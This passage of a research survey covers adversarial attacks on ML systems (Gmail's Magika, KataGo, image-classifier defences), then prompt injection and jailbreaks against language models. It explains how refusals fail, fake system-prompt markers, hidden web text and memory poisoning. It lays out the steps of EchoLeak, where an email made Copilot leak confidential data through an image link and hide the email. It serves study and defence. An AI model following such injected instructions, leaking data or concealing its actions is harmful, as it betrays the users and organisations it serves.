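A malicious file only has to keep working, whereas a doctored road sign has to look harmless to passers-by. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to a criminal as one with ten if it still does its damage. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, their study of Gmail, where attackers have money at stake and can use any method that works.

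Thorough scanning is slow, so Gmail scans attachments in stages. It first checks for signs of known malware. Software that includes a model called Magika then identifies the file type, and a scanner for that type examines the file. An attacker who can make Magika misidentify a PDF may get it sent to a scanner that doesn't check for malicious PDFs. Fooling Magika is easier than fooling the PDF scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Google had also published the version that Gmail was using, so the researchers had full white-box access.

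Researchers used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Changing at most 13 bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they then got a malicious PDF past all of Gmail's checks and into a second account of their own. Besides fooling Magika, they had to choose a PDF that popular virus scanners didn't recognise, remove its file extension and alter it to evade older file-type checks. The recipient's computer also had to open a file with no extension, which one version of Linux did.

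The study shows that a complete attack was possible, but one delivered file isn't enough to estimate a success rate for Gmail as a whole. Google has since replaced the model with a hardened one. Nasr and colleagues estimate that even a well-resourced attacker would now have to change 50 bytes to fool the new model 20% of the time.

### Winning at Go by playing badly

An attacker can exploit a model's errors on legal, visible inputs without disguising anything. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) demonstrates this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

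The second program won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be superhuman. Yet the program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One version of the attack beats KataGo, when KataGo plays without search, by getting it to pass at the wrong moment. Another gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

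KataGo trained by playing against copies of itself. These were strong opponents, but they were unlikely to play such odd moves, so the superhuman program could still have exploitable weaknesses. Its average strength was therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance, just as clean accuracy is for a classifier.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on attacks of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites their announcement that the program should now be "partially resistant to cyclic groups". However, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the core vulnerability persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. The 2024 paper also cites a separate proposal to defend Go programs by using a different network design, the transformer.

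### What real attackers do

Criminals rarely seem to need these methods to get past a spam or phishing filter. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, and that research on evasion has mostly ignored both. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the human effort.

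Their evidence includes data from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages were simply unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades.

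A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector also suggests that the number of queries, the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes, can be misleading. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

Large products are also harder to probe than a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defences, which have several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that send many messages, including the repeated queries that a black-box attack needs. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped.

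Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a simple model of costs to argue that most companies don't need hardened classifiers. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening it. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, that none fools the hardened one, and that all errors cost the same. Hardening then pays only if

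z < A × p

If a classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening it is worthwhile only if accuracy falls by no more than 0.95 percentage points, and counting the extra cost of training lowers that limit further. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the full formula from Raff and colleagues raises the limit to about 8.7 points. They accept that hardening can make sense where attacks cause large losses, as in loan fraud.

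The calculation also needs a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from an adversarial example. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a criminal whose file gets through has no reason to announce it. The phishing data has a similar gap, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about and would have missed any it confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

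Later work has added little. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still described very few cases of attackers using gradients to harm a product. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting intruders on computer networks, relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using such an attack.

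## Which classifier defences survive an attacker who adapts?

Most published defences for image classifiers failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, has resisted these attacks best, but even the leading models misclassify about a quarter of small photographs under attack. Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical proof of robustness, but only against very small changes to an image.

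### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD and similar attacks use the model's gradient to choose how to change an input. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless, so these attacks fail even though a small harmful change still exists. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the image. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a change. But raising a value from 0.549 to 0.551 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so an attacker who finds the right values to change may do more damage than they could without the rounding.

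*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had claimed they would withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the limits each paper had set for the attacker, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Without adversarial training, the six were at most 9% accurate under attack.

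The attackers dealt with three causes of gradient masking. For steps such as rounding, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the real defence but calculates the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. The rounded image is close to the original, so this approximate gradient still leads to images that the classifier misreads. Some defences altered each image at random, which made the gradient for one random version a poor guide to the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over many versions, just as designers of printed stickers average over many camera views. Other defences processed the image repeatedly, and the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control as it passed back through the steps. The attackers searched only among images that this processing would leave unchanged, so they could skip the processing.

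Gradient masking often shows up in test results. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, and an attacker who knows the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If either does worse, the gradient is probably misleading. Another check is to remove the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a classifier for marks on paper ballots kept 16% accuracy under such an attack. The researchers took this as a sign of gradient masking and then improved a different attack.

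Many designers responded by adding adaptive attacks to their own tests, but the attacks were often too weak. In 2020, other researchers broke thirteen more defences that their designers had already tried to test adaptively. Athalye and colleagues point out that the designer has a harder task than the attacker, because the designer must show that no attack works and a single successful one is enough to break the defence.

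### Training on the worst case

One of the two defences that didn't mask gradients was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. It kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, which was consistent with the original claim. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training also allows for an attacker who changes each image:

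minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each value. The attacker tries to solve the inner problem, which is to find the change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer one, which is to find parameters that keep even this loss low. If a photograph of a stop sign has a loss of 0.1 as it is and 3.0 after the worst permitted change, training works on the 3.0. The procedure is:

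1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image to find a permitted change with a high loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels.
4. Shift the parameters slightly to lower this loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, and compute new attacks each time because the parameters have changed.

If the loss were low for every change in S, no permitted attack could succeed. But PGD may not find the change with the highest loss, so adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is safe.

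Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. With seven steps of PGD, each batch needs eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Mądry and colleagues found that robust models also need much larger networks than ordinary ones, because the border between categories has to be more complicated. Some later methods need less computation. On RobustBench, a model trained with a faster method from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model of the same design.

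More computation and data have raised robust accuracy a good deal since then. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. An undefended model on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

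### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom how accurate an undefended model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench with that of undefended models. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column includes only defended models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an undefended model of exactly the same design.

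| Images and attack budget | Defended models | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same design, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The last column is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best undefended models often have better designs too. Bunzel also gives figures that include approximate matches between designs, but the one for CIFAR-100 (17.5 points) looks too high. Bunzel lists the leading CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its match. The match would then have 95.34% accuracy, which is the figure Bunzel uses for the same network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task.

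Bunzel says the most robust model on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, although his chart captions give a maximum of 64%. RobustBench also lists 75.28%, but only as the model's accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench's best estimate of the model's robust accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it in second place.

Gradient masking made the defence in *MeanSparse* (2024) look stronger than it was. The defence adds a step to a network after adversarial training. This step blocks small variations in the network's internal values around their average, which would otherwise carry some of the attacker's change. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. When attackers used BPDA, a technique from 2018, to get a useful gradient through the added step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. RobustBench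 shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with an apparent rise from 42.67% to 44.78% and a fall to 42.25% under the better attack.

It isn't clear that robustness must reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that it must in a simple setting. To see how this can happen, suppose one feature of an image indicates the right label 90% of the time and is too strong for an attacker to reverse. Another 10,000 faint features each lean towards the right label by 0.03 on average, but vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint features indicates the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each of them by 0.06 can make them lean towards the wrong label, so that a model relying on their average is right only 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time,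 with or without an attack.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist for real image collections, because images from different categories are usually far enough apart that a small change can't turn one into the other. It attributes the failure to produce one to current training methods. This is plausible, since people manage both, but it doesn't show how to train such a classifier. The accuracy gap between defended and undefended models has narrowed over time. In Bunzel's data, the average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best undefended model had reached 91.0%.

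Whatever its cause, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs matters to someone choosing a model today. If all errors are equally harmful and every attack fools the undefended CIFAR-10 model with the highest clean accuracy, 99.5%, replacing it with the leading defended model would reduce total errors only if more than 7.3% of inputs were attacks. The cost model of Raff and colleagues gives a lower threshold because it assumes that a hardened model withstands every attack.

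### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to build one from any classifier. To classify an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and classifies them all. The final answer is the label the classifier gives most often.

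Let p be the probability that the classifier gives this label to a noisy copy. If there are two categories and p is above one half, no change smaller than R, measured as a straight-line (L2) distance, can alter the answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1.28 when p is 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is therefore about 0.64. For more than two categories, Cohen and colleagues use the probabilities of the most likely label (p₁) and the runner-up (p₂):

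R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The proof relies on the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small move can't change the label of too many copies. The worst possible classifier has a straight border at right angles to the direction of the move. For this classifier, the probability of the original label falls from p to

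Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point the label may lose its majority. Every other classifier does at least as well. The proof needs no assumptions about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size and to every possible attack within the distance R, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

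The distance is small, however. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change a single value by 163 grey levels out of 255, or all 150,528 values of a photograph by 0.42 of a grey level each. The ImageNet models in the table above are tested against changes of up to four levels in every value. A smoothed classifier would need an R of about 6.1 to cover all such changes.

A larger σ gives a larger R for the same p, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for a distance of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%, and they could certify correct answers for 49% of images. At a distance of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. They also proved that no distance larger than R is safe for every classifier with the same probabilities, so later progress has to come from classifiers that cope better with noise or from using more information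 about the classifier.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it. If it classifies 1,000 noisy copies of an image and they all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives an R of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and each image takes 1,000 runs of the network.

The proof also guarantees only that the model's answer won't change. If the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the guarantee can apply to that wrong answer too. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes to the input, which include many stickers and rotations.

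Other methods calculate limits on how far a change can spread through each layer of a network. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures, a much narrower range than attacks alone can give. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Cleaning inputs and detecting attacks

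Purification defences try to remove the attacker's change from the input rather than change the classifier. Recent versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The defence adds noise to the image to mask the attacker's change, and the diffusion model then removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

Purification did well in early tests, but those tests had the same problems that Athalye and colleagues had described in 2018. The defence is random and takes many steps, so a useful gradient is hard to compute. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by one independent researcher, cites a 2025 study in which the defence's robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradient correctly and tried enough random versions. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not prevent this. Randomised smoothing also combines noise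 with a vote, but its proof of robustness holds whatever gradient the attacker computes.

A defence can also try to detect altered inputs and reject them, but the detector is usually another model that an attacker can fool. An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for a change that both produces the wrong label and gets past the detector. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, adds a second penalty that stays above zero until the detector accepts the image.

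Combining several weak detectors doesn't necessarily help. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested feature squeezing, which compares the model's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, and a combination of several detectors. Adaptive attacks defeated all of them with small changes to the images. The combinations were not much stronger than their parts, partly because adversarial examples made for one defence often worked against others. Attacks would be harder if the attacker couldn't study the detector or see at once whether it had raised an alarm, but that advantage depends on secrecy and may not last.

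### Several kinds of attack at once

Training a model against one kind of input change gives only limited protection against others. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a sparse attack, which alters a few pixels a lot. Scionis and colleagues note that standard leaderboards leave out sparse attacks.

Measurements of robustness to sparse attacks are also less settled. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that changes 20 to 100 pixels of an ImageNet photograph. It reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 points more than an established sparse attack did on the same models, so some earlier estimates of robustness were much too high.

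A good average over several attacks can hide a very poor worst case. Suppose a model gets 60% of images right under one attack and 50% under another. An attacker who can choose between them for each image will succeed unless both attacks fail. If the two attacks fail on mostly different images, robust accuracy could be as low as 10%. A 2023 benchmark that Talluri describes tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri also measured a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. That result comes from one researcher, but a gap of that size is not surprising because the attacks work so differently.

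A trainer can include several kinds of attack in S, but each adds computation, and the model is not guaranteed to withstand any kind left out.

### Are small changes the right target?

Talluri criticises the field for relying on a single measure of distance, because real attackers can combine rotation, compression and changes to what an image shows. The road-sign stickers and malicious files in the previous section support this criticism, since a model that withstands a change of 8/255 to every pixel may be no safer against either.

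The usual argument for studying small changes is that they are the simplest case and nobody has solved it yet. The limit on the attacker's changes is exact, and the right answer is rarely in doubt because a person can barely see the change. Even so, the leading CIFAR-10 model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness against well-defined attackers as a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models, and they call for better measures of what people perceive as similar.

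The reply is a good reason to keep using small changes in research. A defence that fails on this simple problem is unlikely to handle harder ones, and the exact limit on the changes makes exaggerated claims easier to expose, as happened with MeanSparse. The reply is a much weaker reason to choose a product by its leaderboard rank, because robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others, as the results for several attacks at once show.

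In adversarial training, S can be any set of changes, large or small, that the trainer is able to search. For a malware detector, S could include every edit that leaves the file working. For a road-sign classifier, it could include stickers of a certain size seen from many angles. The trainer still has to guess what attackers will do, and a larger set is harder to search and to train against.

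## How are language models manipulated through what they read?

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same input, so anyone who can get text into that input can try to give it instructions. Developers have no reliable way to prevent this. Attackers broke every model in two large public competitions, although there is little evidence so far that criminals have done serious damage this way.

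### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the restrictions the developer trained into the model, while in direct prompt injection, the user works against the company that deployed the model. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), for example, tests how five models behave as customer-service agents when customers try to profit at the company's expense. In both attacks, the user types into the ordinary chat window, and a single message can be both a jailbreak and an injection.

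Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions for attacking AI systems, points out that in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in what the model reads, and the user does nothing wrong. NIST calls the attack "agent hijacking" when the instructions make an agent take harmful actions. A company can close the account of a customer who keeps attacking its chatbot, but someone who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need an account.

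### One sequence of tokens

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages. The system prompt, the request and the messages form one sequence of tokens, all of which affects the model's scores for the next token. A sentence in a message may raise the score of a token that continues the summary, or of one that begins a command to forward a file. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch, because the sentence affects what the agent does even though whoever wrote it has no right to direct the agent.

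Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. Attackers can imitate the markers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports the results of a public competition, lists fake system prompts among the most common successful tricks.

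Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that checks on the format of the input don't work for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format. To summarise an email, a model also has to process its meaning, including any requests the email contains.

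A language model may hold information about which text is an instruction and which is data without that information controlling what the model does next. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to tell the two apart. The probes continued to work when the content and format of the text changed. The researchers then altered the internal values to see whether this would stop agents from following injected instructions. Some alterations reduced the attacks' success when made at the injected text or just before the agent acted, but had little effect at random positions. Alterations that worked for one channel of incoming text worked poorly for others.

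Better training can make a model follow injected instructions less often, but those instructions still reach the model through the same channel as legitimate ones. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

### Why refusals fail

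*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two explanations for why models trained to refuse harmful requests could still be made to answer them. One is that the training objectives compete. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing would conflict with the other two. For example, the attacker may ask the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. Once it has done so, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

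The other explanation is that safety training generalises less widely than the model's abilities. A model learns to read many languages, codes and formats from internet text, while its safety training covers a much smaller range of examples. The model may therefore be able to read a harmful request in an unusual encoding but not have learned to refuse it. A larger model may be easier to attack this way, because it can read encodings that a smaller one can't. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself.

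Their experiments used models from 2023, but later results fit that conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. GPT-4.5, for instance, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break.

### Search and persuasion

Attackers can automate the search for text that manipulates a model. A token can only be replaced by another token, not adjusted slightly like a pixel, so attackers can't use gradients quite as they would on an image. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still use the gradient to pick out promising replacements, try a batch of them, keep the best and repeat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several other methods. Genetic algorithms vary and recombine the most successful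 texts. Another language model can revise a failed attempt using the target's answer, or an attacker can sample many variations of one request. Developers also train models to attack other models.

People can also manipulate a model without any of this, just by talking to it. They may claim authority, invent a fictional setting, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts spread over several messages. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the technology company Cisco compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with conversations against GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media calls these attacks prompt injection, but many would count as jailbreaks in this report because the user was the attacker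 and the content sought included hate speech.

Longer conversations weren't always more effective than single messages. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, single messages succeeded 64.9% of the time and conversations 30.9%. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A low success rate for single messages is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist an attacker who persists over a longer conversation.

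### Hidden text, images and memory

An indirect attacker usually wants to hide the instructions from human readers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes web pages with text shrunk to a single pixel, made almost transparent or placed in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display. These tricks work because many agents rely on a program that extracts the text from the page's code, often including the hidden parts, and passes it all to the model.

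An attacker can also manipulate a model through images, in two ways. The image can contain written instructions, which a model can read much as it reads typed text. The attacker can also alter the pixels slightly, as with the panda, so that the model responds as if it had received an instruction. The gradient methods used to attack image classifiers apply directly to these pixel changes. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are exposed to any image or advertisement that appears on the screen.

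Some agents also store notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets false information or instructions into these notes. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the security company Forcepoint demonstrated this on a travel assistant. The assistant's browser tool fetched a page that looked like ordinary travel advice but contained hidden text about a fake booking provider. The assistant stored the text as a useful fact and later recommended the fake provider to a user who asked for travel advice. Unlike an ordinary injection, which ends with the session, this one could affect any later session that used the note.

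The delay also makes the attack hard to detect. Techno-Science's German-language article *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein* reports on a 16-day experiment with eight simulated worlds of ten agents each. Some agents labelled planted content as dangerous and warned others about it, but sometimes kept interacting with it. In one case, agents stored a malicious web address and visited it about 46 hours later, so a check right after the attack would have found nothing wrong. The researchers built these worlds to expose weaknesses, and Forcepoint built its assistant to show one, so neither result indicates how often memory poisoning happens in practice.

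### From an email to leaked data

EchoLeak, officially CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. As Reddy and Gujral describe it, the attack needed only one email from an outsider and went as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were an ordinary business request to the employee. Microsoft had a classifier for detecting injections, but it didn't flag the email.
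2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's software searched for relevant material and added the attacker's email to the model's input, along with confidential information.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model wrote an answer that included a link to an image. The confidential information was part of the image's web address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but missed links written in one particular format.
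4. The employee's program tried to load the image automatically. It would normally have blocked an unknown website, so the attacker had directed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service requested the address from the attacker's server, which received the confidential information.

The email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

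Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence that a complete attack on a widely used product was possible, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

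*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Later in 2025, OpenAI fixed a similar flaw, known as ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The request that carried the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed it.

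### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long competition held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces and services. In one scenario, they had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user whom the system prompt described as 14. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of violation the organisers tested.

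Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the gap may come from differences in which participants tried which attacks. A session could include many attempts, so these percentages are higher than the success rate per attempt, which was about 3.4%.

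Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up competition limited to indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. One planted email, for example, had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and omit it from its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

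If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 26 attempts for a 90% chance of breaking a model with an attack success rate of 8.5%, and about 460 for one with a rate of 0.5%. The more robust model takes more effort to break, but software can easily make 460 attempts. Real attempts vary a lot in quality, so these numbers are rough.

Participants in the follow-up could see the conversation before the injected text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the agent has only one turn to respond. The bound doesn't apply to attacks carried out over several turns.

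More recent tests show that an attack's success depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. It first used fixed injections, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injected text based on what the agent did. The table gives success rates for four of the agents. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in an application.

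| Model behind the agent | Fixed text | Adapted text | Adapted: change the answer | Adapted: change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 looked the safest of the four against fixed text but was much easier to break than Sonnet 5 when the attacker adapted. Extra attempts alone would not explain GPT-5.5's result, because 64 independent attempts with a 0.5% chance of success each would succeed at least once on only 27% of tasks. The attacker's revisions must therefore have helped, unless the original injections were unusually weak. On 284 of the tasks, adapted attacks succeeded against all seven agents, so switching to another of these models would not have prevented them.

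### Injections on the open web

Injections on the web are easier to find than their victims. Google searched monthly copies of the public web, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases that often appear in injections. Many pages with these phrases are articles about security, so a language model sorted the results and people checked them. Most real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions for summarising or avoiding the page. A smaller number were meant to steal data or delete files.

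In its scan, Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The scan also left out most social media and would have missed injections that avoid the familiar phrases, as the EchoLeak email did. Google found few advanced attacks and thought the file-deleting instructions it saw were unlikely to work.

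Other companies have found attempts to steal money. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can make purchases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found hidden text on websites that tried to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings show that people are trying such attacks, but not how many agents have paid.

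Attackers also plant instructions in the tools that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes how Ox Security, a software security company, studied 542,207 open-source components. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the servers using it that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or misleading tool instructions. This figure doesn't show how common such instructions are among all servers that use the protocol.

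### Why permissions matter

For EchoLeak to work, Copilot had to read text from an outsider, have access to confidential files, follow the instructions in the text and have a way to send data out. The same email could have distorted a summary written by a model with no access to the files, but it couldn't have leaked them. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox Security says that in such attacks the agent "already has the permissions it needs", and the attacker only has to get it to use them.

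*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that operates a web browser. Other browser extensions could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail. The cause was a missing check on clicks, not injected text. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity high by default but critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it would then read the email silently.

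Agents with more permissions also tend to read more. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and 2% of injections work. The agent would be hijacked about once every 500 days, but a company with 500 such agents would have about one hijacking a day. A hijacked agent that can only write summaries might produce a misleading paragraph, while one that can make payments might lose as much money as its payment limit allows.

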